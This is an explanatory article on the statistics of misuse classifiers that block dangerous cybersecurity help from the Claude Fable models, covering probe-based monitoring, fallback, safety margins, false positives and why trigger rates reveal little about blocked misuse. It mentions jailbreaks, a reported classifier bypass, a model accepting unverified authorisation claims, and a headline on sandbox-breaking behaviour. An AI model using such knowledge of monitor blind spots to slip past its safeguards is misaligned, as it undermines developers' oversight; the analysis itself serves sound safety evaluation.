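# What Trigger Rates Reveal About Classifiers That Block Dangerous Cyber Assistance

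## What is a misuse classifier, and what does it mean for one to trigger?

A *misuse classifier* is an automated system, separate from the AI model it guards, that monitors the model's inputs, internal activity or outputs and blocks exchanges it classifies as potentially harmful. Developers also train models to decline dangerous requests, but a classifier can stop an exchange when the model would have complied. Developers use these classifiers with their strongest models largely because those models have become very good at finding software flaws and writing *exploits*, programs that use a flaw to break into a system.

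A *trigger* is a single decision by a misuse classifier to block or reroute an exchange, whether or not the exchange was harmful. The *trigger rate* is the number of triggers divided by the total number of requests, sessions or users. Developers sometimes publish this rate. When Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, for example, it reported that more than 95% of sessions had run without a trigger. That figure covers triggers for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model together.

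Most sessions, then, never trigger the classifiers. This does not obviously show whether the classifiers stop attackers. Attackers are presumably a small part of Fable's traffic, so the trigger rate could be below 5% whether the classifiers blocked nearly all of them or hardly any.

### Why the text of a request is not enough

Cybersecurity is *dual-use*, meaning that the same skills serve both defence and attack. An engineer who wants to ship a safe product asks a model to search the code for flaws. An intruder with a copy of that code can send the same request, and the same answer would help both. Companies also hire *penetration testers* to break into their own networks, and these testers write exploits, steal passwords and move from one machine to the next much as a criminal would. In a July 2026 account of what its classifiers should block, Anthropic attributes the difference to context: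 "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?"

The authorisation usually sits in a contract that the model never sees. A user can paste in the contract or claim to have one, but so can an attacker, and the model is not a dependable judge of such claims. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the underlying model accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5, another recent Claude model. A doctor can often follow an unclear screening result with a more exact test, but there may be no such test for a request to write an exploit, because the missing fact lies outside the conversation.

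### One design, step by step

Fable and Mythos are two forms of the same model. Fable is open to everyone and has safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is available to vetted organisations with some of those safeguards relaxed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the version released in November. The fullest description of the cyber classifiers, which Anthropic published for Fable 5.1 in September, covers a two-stage system.

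As a language model reads and writes, it computes long lists of numbers, called *activations*, that encode what it is processing. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to recognise a pattern in those numbers. Fable's screening begins with a probe that checks all traffic and escalates whatever it flags as related to cybersecurity. Checking every exchange is practical because the model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds little computation.

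Escalated traffic goes to a second classifier, a separate language model that Anthropic trained for this purpose. The system combines this classifier's output with the probe's to determine whether to block the conversation, so an escalation alone does not count as a trigger. If the system allows the exchange, the user receives the answer as usual and sees no sign that a second model examined it.

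Running the second classifier only on exchanges the probe escalates saves computation, but it also means the second classifier can't catch harmful exchanges the probe misses. Suppose the probe escalates 90 of every 100 harmful exchanges, and the system blocks nine in ten of those. It then blocks 81 and misses 19. Ten of those 19 never reached the second classifier, so improving it would not have caught them. The two stages also benefit harmless users, because the system blocks an exchange only if both stages flag it.

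Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the original Fable 5 describes the same two stages, but its probe escalated traffic flagged as "suspicious", while the later card uses "cyber related". The difference may only be in wording. If the probe did change, it now passes more traffic to the second stage for judgement, so the first stage should miss fewer harmful exchanges.

Anthropic trained the classifiers on exchanges that broke its rules, variants of those exchanges that imitate *jailbreaks* (prompts that get past a model's safeguards), and attacks generated by automated systems built to probe the defences. It gave extra weight to long *agentic* tasks, in which the model works through many steps with software tools. In such tasks, a classifier may trigger late. On ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model tries to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits,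 Anthropic found that Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average, when the model had already done some of the work.

Material the user didn't write can also trigger a classifier. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its stored memory of earlier conversations. If a user asks for a summary of a folder, a single document in it could trigger the classifier.

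### What happens after a trigger

In the Claude apps, the usual result is *fallback*, which means the system sends the blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. For offensive cybersecurity, that model is the older Claude Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on Opus unless the user switches back, which may trigger the classifier again because the original request is still in the conversation. Anthropic explains that users can also turn off automatic switching. A blocked request then pauses the conversation until they edit the request or send it to a weaker model themselves.

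Software that uses the model through the API gets no fallback unless its developer has asked for one. According to *Refusals and fallback*, in Anthropic's developer documentation, the program receives an ordinary successful response with the stop reason "refusal" and a category, here "cyber". The refusal can come before any output or partway through an answer. If it comes partway through, Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial text, though in a streamed response they have already received it. On Managed Agents, a separate Anthropic product for running agents, the refused turn ends and the session goes idle, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*.

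Fallback makes triggers harder to count. When a developer has set it up and a conversation falls back once, the API normally sends later requests in that conversation to the older model for about an hour without trying Fable first. Anthropic does this to avoid repeating an attempt that the classifier would predictably decline. The classifier makes no new decision to block those later requests, even though its first decision still determines which model answers them.

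When a classifier triggers on a cyber task, the request therefore usually goes to a weaker model instead of being refused outright. This fallback model has its own safety systems and may itself decline the request. The classifiers triggered so consistently on cyber tests that Anthropic treats Fable 5.1's cyber ability as nearly identical to Opus 4.8's.

### What the classifiers are supposed to block

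The text of a request rarely shows who is asking, so Anthropic sorts requests by the kind of activity involved. Its July 2026 policy for Fable 5 has four classes.

| Class | Two examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware; sabotaging a power or water system through its digital controls | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Developing an exploit; moving from one compromised machine to others in the same network | Block, until better controls can limit access to known good actors |
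| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Fixing a flaw that someone has already identified; responding to a break-in | Allow |

An activity falls in the prohibited class when it offers attackers far more than it offers defenders. Anthropic acknowledges that the line is not clean. Defenders regularly practise some of the prohibited activities, such as evading antivirus software, but the policy blocks them anyway because they do so much damage in real attacks. Some closely related activities fall at opposite ends of the scale. For example, debugging malware is prohibited, while taking it apart to learn how it works is benign.

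A request's risk class can depend on more than the request itself. Searching for a vulnerability (an exploitable flaw) is high-risk if widely available models cannot easily find it, and low-risk if they can. The same search can therefore move from high-risk to low-risk when a competitor releases a better model. In September Anthropic used a different rule for Fable 5.1, which lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities but still blocks searches of compiled *binaries*, the machine-readable form in which most commercial software is sold. Defenders normally have their own source code and attackers often do not, so the form of the code is an imperfect proxy for authorisation, which the classifier cannot check. Anthropic accepts that the filter will also block some people who search binaries for innocent reasons.

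### The safety margin

Fable 5 blocks a large fraction of low-risk requests by design. Any classifier makes mistakes near its boundary, so a developer who wants to miss fewer harmful requests can move the boundary outwards to block some that are probably harmless. This extra band of blocked requests is called the *safety margin*. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a request "has to look very clearly safe" to get through. Many classifiers score each exchange and block everything above a threshold, so the developer can widen the margin by lowering the threshold.

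Fable 5 launched with a much larger margin than any earlier Claude model. Anthropic knew this would frustrate users and accepted that so it could release the model's other abilities widely. At the end of June 2026, it added another classifier in response to a reported bypass and said the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the boundary unlocks only requests that were probably harmless anyway.

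Because of the margin, the term *false positive* can have two meanings. In July Anthropic used it for any benign prompt that the classifiers block, including prompts inside the margin. The September system card explains it as "uses the classifier is not intended to block", which might exclude harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose. Under this narrower meaning, false positives could fall while users still had just as much harmless work blocked. That does not seem to have happened with Fable 5.1, since Anthropic also found that it blocked significantly less defensive coding work than Fable 5 had. But a reader who compares two statements about false positives has to check which meaning each one uses. In the statistics of screening, the term has the broad meaning and covers any harmless exchange that the classifier blocks, whatever the reason.

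False positives appear to be a bigger problem in cybersecurity than in some other fields. Anthropic measures few false positives in biology and two other categories, and it charges API customers for refusals in those categories that arrive before any output. As of September 2026, it did not charge for such refusals in cybersecurity.

### Four possible outcomes

Misuse classifiers can be described in the same standard way as medical screening tests, which flag some healthy people and miss some sick ones. An exchange is either harmful or harmless, and the classifier either blocks it or lets it through, so there are four possible outcomes. Here, a harmful exchange is one that would help someone attack a system without permission. In an invented example, a classifier screens 10,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful.

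| | Harmful | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 80 (true positives) | 320 (false positives) | 400 |
| Let through | 20 (false negatives, or misses) | 9,580 (true negatives) | 9,600 |
| All | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The main measures of a screening test are all fractions taken from this table:

- The *base rate*, also called prevalence, is the share of all traffic that is truly harmful: 100 of 10,000, or 1%.
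- *Sensitivity* is the share of harmful exchanges that the classifier blocks: 80 of 100, or 80%. Papers on machine learning call it recall.
- *Specificity* is the share of harmless exchanges that the classifier lets through: 9,580 of 9,900, or about 96.8%. The *false positive rate* is the remainder, about 3.2%.
- *Positive predictive value* is the share of triggers that were truly harmful: 80 of 400, or 20%. Papers on machine learning call it precision.

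The trigger rate in this example is 400 of 10,000, or 4%.

Sensitivity and positive predictive value are easy to confuse because both are calculated from the same 80 harmful exchanges that the classifier blocked. Sensitivity is their share of all harmful exchanges, and positive predictive value is their share of all triggers. In the example, the classifier blocks four in five harmful exchanges even though four in five triggers are false alarms. Someone who finds mostly innocent requests in a sample of blocked ones can therefore infer that positive predictive value is low, but can't infer anything about sensitivity.

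A wider safety margin blocks more harmful exchanges but also more harmless ones. Suppose the developer widens the margin for the classifier in the table, and it now blocks ten of the 20 harmful exchanges it used to miss, along with another 600 harmless ones. Sensitivity rises from 80% to 90%, the trigger rate rises from 4% to about 10%, and positive predictive value falls from 20% to about 9%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much damage the ten extra harmful exchanges would have done and on what the 600 blocked users lose.

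Every measure in the list above, including the base rate, depends on how "harmful" is defined. Anthropic's definition differs from the one used in the table, though neither is wrong. Anthropic reports recall for its cyber classifiers as the share of harmful examples flagged, and for the general public it counts both prohibited use and high-risk dual use as harmful. If a penetration tester with a signed contract asked for an exploit, blocking the request would be a success under Anthropic's definition but a false positive under the table's, which treats the request as harmless.

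A developer can read the last column of the table, 400 blocked and 9,600 let through, from its logs. A published trigger rate contains only the information in that column. To fill in the other two columns, someone has to judge individual exchanges, including many that the classifier let through, and for dual-use requests the transcript often doesn't show whether the user had permission.

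## What can a single trigger rate tell us about blocked misuse?

A trigger rate counts correct blocks and false alarms together. To see how much of it could be blocked misuse, write the rate as the sum of those two parts. Let T be the trigger rate, π the base rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. Harmful exchanges make up a share π of all traffic, and the classifier blocks a share s of them, so correct blocks amount to πs. Harmless exchanges make up the other 1 − π. The classifier wrongly blocks a share 1 − c of those, which adds (1 − π)(1 − c). The trigger rate is therefore

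T = πs + (1 − π)(1 − c)

In the earlier table of 10,000 exchanges, correct blocks made up 0.8% of traffic and false alarms made up 3.2%, for a trigger rate of 4%.

The developer's logs supply T, but π, s and c are all unknown, and one equation cannot determine three unknowns. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use this equation for the share of people who test positive for a disease. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, describe the model as having three parameters but only one piece of information. If harmful exchanges are rarer than triggers, and triggers are a minority of traffic, then any sensitivity from zero to 100% fits the published rate, with a slightly different false positive rate for each.

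### An example with 10 million sessions

Suppose a model handles 10 million sessions in a month and its classifier triggers in 500,000 of them, a rate of 5%. Suppose also that 1,000 of the sessions, or one in 10,000, are harmful. That base rate does not come from any developer's data. Two very different classifiers could produce this trigger rate.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions blocked, of 1,000 | 800 | 0 |
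| Harmless sessions blocked, of 9,999,000 | 499,200 | 500,000 |
| Trigger rate | 5% | 5% |
| False positive rate | 4.9925% | 5.0005% |
| Positive predictive value | 0.16% | 0% |

Classifier A stops four in five harmful sessions and Classifier B stops none. But B's false positive rate is 0.008 percentage points higher, so the two classifiers have the same trigger rate.

The problem would remain without this exact coincidence. Suppose the developer improves Classifier B so that it catches all 1,000 harmful sessions instead of none, without changing how it treats harmless ones. Triggers rise from 500,000 to 501,000, and the trigger rate rises from 5.00% to 5.01%. Even if the classifier and its users stayed the same, and sessions were independent, chance would typically move the count by about 700 triggers from one batch of 10 million sessions to the next, which is not much less than the 1,000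 triggers added by the improvement.

Since the base rate is a guess, it is worth checking how much the result depends on it.

| Harmful sessions, of 10 million | Change in trigger rate from catching none to catching all | Highest possible positive predictive value at a 5% trigger rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 percentage points | 0.02% |
| 1,000 | 0.01 percentage points | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 percentage points | 2% |
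| 100,000 | 1 percentage point | 20% |

The change is easier to see when misuse is more common, but we still can't determine the sensitivity from a single rate. In the last row, a trigger rate of 5% is equally consistent with a classifier that catches no misuse and blocks 5.05% of harmless sessions and one that catches all of it and blocks 4.04% of harmless sessions.

Real detectors can differ this much at similar false positive rates. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that look for jailbreaks in a model's internal activity. They set one design, called MTK, to flag about 5% of harmless prompts from real users, and ran it on four open models. On a fresh set of harmless prompts, it flagged 4.2% with Vicuna and 4.8% with Mistral. But against one family of published jailbreaks, it caught 2.6% of prompts with Vicuna and all of them with Mistral. If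 jailbreaks were a tiny part of traffic, the two trigger rates would have been similar. The Mistral result was partly luck, since the median over 50 runs with different random choices was about 30%, but an outsider couldn't learn that from the trigger rate either.

### What the rate does establish

When misuse is rare, a trigger rate is much better evidence about harmless users than about attackers, because it nearly equals the false positive rate. False positives cannot outnumber triggers, so the false positive rate is at most T/(1 − π), which is 5.0005% in the example. It is lowest, at 4.9905%, if the classifier catches every harmful session. The false positive rate is therefore known to within 0.01 percentage points, even though the sensitivity could be anything from 0 to 100%.

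Epidemiologists have used this ceiling in practice. In the autumn of 2020, Slovakia gave 3.6 million people a rapid coronavirus test but did not systematically check the positive results against a more exact test. In *Analysis of the specificity of a COVID-19 antigen test*, Hledík, Polechová and colleagues (2021) assumed the worst case, in which every positive was false. In the county with the lowest rate, 100 of 34,307 people had tested positive. After allowing for chance and for having picked the lowest of 79 counties, the researchers concluded that the test's specificity was at least 99.6%.

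Hledík and colleagues assumed only that the test was no worse than chance, meaning that infected people were at least as likely to test positive as healthy ones. The overall positive rate is a weighted average of the rates in those two groups, so under that assumption it can't be lower than the rate among the healthy, however many people were infected. They add that sensitivity can't be estimated from the same data, even with 3.6 million tests.

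The same reasoning applies to Fable 5, for which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports a launch trigger rate of less than 5% of sessions. If the classifiers do no worse than chance, they triggered in less than 5% of harmless sessions. The figure covers several kinds of classifier, so the same limit applies to the cyber classifiers alone. But it applies only to the traffic that Anthropic counted. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back to the older model on roughly 8% of the tasks in its benchmark index.

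Correct blocks can't outnumber harmful sessions, so someone who also knows the base rate can calculate a ceiling on positive predictive value, π/T. In the example, that is 1,000 out of 500,000, or 0.2%, however good the classifier is. For at least half of the triggers to be correct at a 5% trigger rate, at least 2.5% of all sessions, or one in 40, would have to be harmful. Knowing only that the trigger rate is "less than 5%" isn't enough to calculate the ceiling, because the ceiling rises as the rate falls.

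The ceiling on positive predictive value also depends on what counts as harmful. Suppose the 10 million sessions include 99,000 in which professionals do authorised exploit work, as well as the 1,000 from intruders. Under Anthropic's broader definition, all 100,000 sessions count as harmful, and positive predictive value could be as high as 20%. But under that definition, a classifier that blocked all 99,000 professional sessions and none of the 1,000 intruder sessions would have a sensitivity of 99%. This case is extreme, but intruders have more reason than professionals to disguise their requests.

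A trigger count also measures the burden that the classifier places on users and reviewers. In the example, it interrupts one session in 20. If reviewers spent two minutes on each trigger, they would need more than 16,000 hours, which is roughly ten people working for a year. They could read a random sample instead, but a sample of 1,000 triggers from Classifier A would contain only 1.6 harmful sessions on average, and would have about a one in five chance of containing none. Reviewers could then mistake Classifier A for Classifier B. If they could recognise harmful sessions, reviewers could estimate from a much larger sample that Classifier A had caught about 800 of them. To calculate its sensitivity, they would still need to know how many it had missed.

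If the trigger rate, T, is lower than the share of sessions that are harmful, π, the classifier must be missing some misuse. A classifier can't block more harmful sessions than it has triggers, so its sensitivity is at most T/π. If it triggers in only 300 of the 10 million sessions and 1,000 are harmful, it catches at most 30% of the harmful sessions and misses at least 700. This limit will seldom be useful to a developer that sets a wide safety margin. At a trigger rate of 5%, for example, it would be useful only if more than one session in 20 were harmful.

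### The same problem in intrusion detection

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before AI developers built misuse classifiers. An *intrusion detection system* monitors a network or its logs and raises an alarm when activity looks like a break-in. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small site whose computers write a million log records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, which gives a base rate of 20 records in a million, or 2 in 100,000.

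Axelsson then calculated what share of alarms would be real, which is the positive predictive value under another name.

| Share of intrusions detected | False alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | about 2% |

Cutting detection from 100% to 70% makes little difference to the result. Raising the false alarm rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 makes it far worse, even though that still sounds excellent. People commit the *base-rate fallacy* when they judge a positive result by the accuracy of the test and ignore how rare the condition is. Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise intrusions. Several of the detectors whose published results he reviewed had false alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times higher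 than the rate he thought necessary.

In the 10-million-session example, Classifier A could block no more than 800 harmless sessions, a false positive rate of 0.008%, to meet the same standard of half its triggers being correct, but it blocks more than 600 times that many.

But Axelsson's standard depends on how people respond to alarms. He cites studies of power stations and other industrial plants suggesting that operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. An intrusion alarm has no effect until somebody acts on it, so even a sensitive detector gives no protection if its operators ignore it. A later paper, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, describes the resulting dilemma, in which acting on every alarm is costly but ignoring alarms makes the system useless.

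A misuse classifier blocks sessions without waiting for human review, so Classifier A stops 800 harmful sessions even though it also blocks 624 harmless ones for each of them. Whether stopping the harmful sessions justifies the false blocks is a separate question. Axelsson's argument applies in full only to people who review the triggers afterwards, for example to decide which accounts to close, because only one in every 625 sessions they read would be harmful.

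Axelsson also described the fallacy in reverse. When intrusions are very rare, the absence of an alarm is almost always correct, however good or bad the detector is. In the example, 9.5 million sessions do not trigger the classifier. Under Classifier A, 99.998% of these are harmless, and under Classifier B, which catches nothing, 99.989% are. A developer could therefore truthfully report that more than 99.9% of the sessions its classifier let through were harmless, even if the classifier had never stopped an attacker.

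### Can the equation be solved for the base rate?

An obvious repair is to measure the sensitivity and specificity separately, on test exchanges whose true status is known, and then to solve the equation for the base rate. Multiplying the base rate by 1 − s would give the share of traffic that is harmful and gets through. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, proposed this correction for medical screening, after showing that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. Their formula, now called the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, is the trigger-rate equation rearranged:

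π = (T + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

The numerator is the trigger rate minus the false positive rate, which removes the triggers that harmless traffic would produce. The denominator is the sensitivity minus the false positive rate, which corrects for the harmful exchanges that the classifier misses. If the sensitivity equals the false positive rate, the classifier can't distinguish harmful from harmless exchanges, and the formula divides by zero.

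With Classifier A's exact sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 95.0075%, the formula gives the correct 1,000 harmful sessions. But suppose the developer measures the specificity as 95.1075%, which is 0.1 percentage points too high. The developer then expects about 10,000 too few false positives, and the unexpected triggers are counted as harmful sessions. Because the formula also adjusts for harmful sessions the classifier misses, the estimate rises by more than 10,000, to about 14,300, an error of about 13 times the true number. If the measured specificity is 0.1 percentage points too low, the estimate is about minus 12,300 harmful sessions.

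A negative estimate can serve as a warning. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain that it means the assumed sensitivity and specificity could not have produced the observed rate at any base rate. The developer would learn that at least one of its figures was wrong for this traffic. The estimate of 14,300 is just as wrong, but it looks plausible, so it would not alert the developer.

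Medical researchers have made this kind of error. In April 2020 a team tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for coronavirus antibodies. Fifty people, or 1.5%, tested positive. After adjusting for differences between its sample and the county's population, the team reported that between 2.5% and 4.2% of residents had been infected, many times the official count. The team based its estimate of the test's specificity on 401 samples known to be negative, two of which had tested positive, a false positive rate of 0.5%.

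That sample was too small to rule out a true false positive rate of 1.5%. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (Toulis, 2020) points out that such a rate would produce about 50 positives even if nobody had been infected. *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020) reanalysed the data and found that they fitted any infection rate from zero to 1.8%. Uncertainty about specificity matters less when the condition is common. Toulis used a different method, which checks each combination of prevalence and error rates against the data, and got a range of zero to 2% for the California studies but 13% to 17% for New York State, where far more people had been infected.

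Harmful sessions are presumably much rarer than coronavirus infections were in either place, so a developer would need to know its classifier's specificity far more precisely. In the example, it would have to label about 4.75 million harmless sessions to reduce the standard error of the false positive rate to 0.01 percentage points, which is still as large as the base rate it wants to measure. Anyone who could label that many sessions correctly could count the harmful ones directly, without the formula.

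A large test set would not be enough if its harmless exchanges differed from those in live traffic. Lewis and Torgerson stress that a test's accuracy depends on the population. When Tehabsim and colleagues set the MTK detector's threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated collection, it flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model. When they set the threshold on real users' prompts instead, the detector came much closer to the target, flagging between 3.2% and 5.4% of a separate set from the same source. But even the smallest deviation from 5%, 0.2 percentage points, is 20 times the base rate in the example. Some of this deviation is chance because the separate set had only 500 prompts, but a developer with a test set of that size would have the same problem.

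Solving for the sensitivity instead has the same problem. Suppose a developer knew that exactly 1,000 sessions were harmful, and used its measured specificity to work out how many of the 500,000 triggers were correct. An error of 0.01 percentage points in the specificity would change the answer by about 1,000 sessions, so a classifier that caught none of the harmful sessions could appear to have caught them all.

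Data from more than one test could help. Lewis and Torgerson explain that if three tests are run on the same people and their errors are independent, the pattern of agreement among the tests gives seven independent counts, which is enough to estimate the prevalence and each test's sensitivity and specificity. A developer could run three classifiers over the same traffic, but their errors would probably not be independent. If an attacker describes a break-in as routine maintenance, all three may label the session harmless for the same reason.

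## Can published trigger rates be compared across products, users and dates?

A single trigger rate is almost no evidence of a classifier's sensitivity, and a fall in the rate from one release to the next doesn't by itself show that the classifier has improved. Anthropic has announced several such falls for Fable, but they are hard to compare because they use different units and cover different traffic and different classifiers. Even when two figures are comparable, a more lenient classifier could have produced the same fall as a more accurate one.

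### The published figures

| Date (2026) | Version | Reported figure | Unit | Traffic | Classifiers covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Fable 5 at launch | Less than 5% | Sessions with a trigger | "Early data" | Cyber, biology and chemistry, and copying of the model, pooled |
| July | Fable 5 after its return | More false alarms, no number | None | Routine coding and debugging | New cyber classifier |
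| August | Fable 5 | About 85% fewer | Fallbacks | Anthropic's products | Biology |
| September | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer than Fable 5 | Interventions per session | Claude Code, a programming agent | Cyber |
| November | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer than Fable 5.1 | Blocks | The claude.ai chat app, Claude Code and Cowork, an agent for office work | Cyber (about 60% fewer) and biology (about 40% fewer) |

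Only the first row contains a trigger rate. Anthropic published it on 9 June, the day Fable 5 became available, so the sessions it was based on presumably came from early-access customers or Anthropic's own staff rather than the general public.

The only information for July is the warning that came with the new classifier. Users noticed a change, and many thought the model itself had become worse, according to the blogger paddo's *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026). An outside testing firm then found that the model was the same and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

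Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reports an 85% fall in biology-related fallbacks. In September, Anthropic described the biology improvement since launch as 85% fewer triggers on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two figures measure different things, because the first also counts fallbacks on professional research, which Fable still sends to another model.

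The 60% figure from September has a similar problem. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* first reports it as 60% fewer false positives and later as about 60% fewer interventions per Claude Code session. An intervention is any trigger, right or wrong. Because misuse is rare, the two reductions should be nearly equal if "false positive" is meant in the broad sense. But Anthropic attributes part of the reduction to letting Fable 5.1 search for vulnerabilities, and it had deliberately blocked many of those searches before. The narrow sense of "false positive" excludes deliberate blocks, so allowing those searches could not have reduced the number of false positives in that sense.

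*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the November figures, which come from early testing by Anthropic. The figures also allow a rough estimate of cyber's share of all blocks, which Anthropic did not announce. If cyber blocks fell by 60%, biology blocks by 40% and the total by 55%, and other classifiers added little, cyber accounted for about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks in that test. All three percentages are rounded, so the true share could easily be two thirds or five sixths.

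Multiplying the reductions together is misleading, because the 5% starting rate pools several classifiers and the 60% cut covers only one. That method would give 2% after the 60% cut and 0.9% after the further 55% cut. But if cyber caused a fifth of the triggers at launch, a 60% cut in cyber triggers would reduce the pooled rate only from 5% to 4.4%.

The baseline for the September reduction is also unclear. Anthropic compares Fable 5.1 with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which probably means the ones in force that summer, after the July classifier had raised the rate. If that classifier had doubled cyber triggers, a 60% cut would leave them only 20% below their level at launch. Anthropic reports in the system card that Fable 5.1 produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch. If that comparison uses the same unit as the 60% cut, the July classifier would have raised false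 positives by a factor of less than 2.5.

The two successive 60% cyber reductions can't be combined into an 84% reduction, because the first applies to Claude Code alone and the second to three products. Anthropic's older classifiers aren't a better baseline either, since in biology they covered only a narrow selection of questions about bioweapons.

### Requests, sessions and users

The same classifier, running on the same traffic, can have a low trigger rate per request and a high one per session. If each request triggers the classifier with probability p, independently of the others, then a session of n requests contains at least one trigger with probability

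1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each request independently has a 0.1% chance of triggering the classifier, 4.9% of 50-request sessions would contain a trigger. A developer could truthfully publish either the 0.1% rate per request or the 4.9% rate per session. At the same rate per request, 0.5% of five-request chats and 18% of 200-request coding sessions would contain a trigger. If Claude Code had a higher rate per session than the chat app, longer sessions might fully explain the difference.

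Session length can also change when the model changes. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 matched or beat Fable 5 on agentic coding benchmarks at roughly half the cost per task. Lower prices may explain some of that saving. But if the new model also takes fewer steps per task, the classifier has fewer chances to trigger in each session, and interventions per session would fall even if the classifier stayed the same.

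The formula assumes that triggers are independent. Real triggers probably cluster within sessions, because a file that triggers the classifier stays in the conversation, and within users, because a penetration tester, for example, does much the same work every day. Suppose 500 users each run 20 sessions of 50 requests, and 500 of the 500,000 requests trigger the classifier. The table compares triggers that fall at random with triggers concentrated among 10 users, who each have ten triggers in each of five sessions.

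| | Spread at random | Clustered |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that trigger | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Sessions with a trigger | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| Users with a trigger | 63% | 2% |

In the clustered case, the rates per session and per user are far lower, but the ten affected users are much worse off because the classifier interrupts a quarter of their sessions, ten times in each. A developer that publishes only the rate per session could make almost any classifier look unobtrusive if its triggers are concentrated in a small profession.

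Anthropic has estimated the reach of a different safeguard as a share of both traffic and organisations. This safeguard is meant to stop people from using Fable 5 to develop competing AI models, and it quietly makes the model less effective instead of blocking the request. Simon Willison, a software developer, quotes Anthropic's estimate that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, "concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations". If those organisations each sent an average amount of traffic and accounted for nearly all of the interventions, the safeguard would affect at least 30% of what they sent. They may well send more than average, which would make the share smaller, but 0.03% is clearly a poor description of how often the safeguard would affect them.

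The Fable 5.1 announcement uses interventions per session, which can fall without any change in the share of sessions with at least one trigger. Suppose the old classifier interrupted certain sessions five times each and the new one interrupts the same sessions twice each. Interventions per session have fallen by 60%, but the share of sessions interrupted is the same.

Fallback complicates the count further. Suppose the tenth request in a 50-request API session triggers the classifier, and the older model answers that request and the remaining 40 without a new check by Fable's classifiers. One request in 50 (2%) triggered the classifier, but the older model answered 41 of the 50 (82%). Counted by session, the trigger rate is 100%, because the one session included a trigger.

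### The mix of traffic

Independent testers found very different trigger rates for Fable 5 in June, although they were all testing the same product at about the same time. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* collects their results:

- The model refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult academic questions.
- It refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, which consists of long tasks for AI agents.
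- The testing firm Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

These rates are all consistent with the figure of less than 5% at launch, because ordinary users rarely ask science exam questions. They are also weak evidence about the cyber classifiers, because many of the triggers came from science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, the classifiers flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology", and most of the fallbacks Artificial Analysis recorded on its own index were on science questions.

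Anthropic's benchmark results for both forms of the newer model give a better indication for cyber. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The two models are identical apart from their safeguards, and paddo notes that the tasks have nothing to do with cybersecurity. Each intervention can turn at most one success into a failure, so, leaving chance aside, the safeguards intervened in at least 5.1% of attempts. The true share was probably higher, since Opus 4.8 took over the interrupted tasks and presumably solved some of them.

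Ordinary traffic is a mixture as well, and the mixture changes. Suppose a classifier triggers in 90% of sessions about cybersecurity and in 2% of all others. If cybersecurity makes up 2% of sessions, the overall trigger rate is

0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 2% = 3.76%

If the share of cybersecurity sessions drops to 1%, the overall rate falls by almost a quarter, to 2.88%, even though the classifier has not changed.

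A shift in the mix can even hide the fact that a classifier has become more intrusive. Suppose that, as the share of cybersecurity sessions drops to 1%, the trigger rate rises to 92% in those sessions and 2.1% in the others. The overall rate still falls, from 3.76% to 3.0%. This is an example of *Simpson's paradox*, in which a rate rises in every group but falls overall because the groups' relative sizes have changed.

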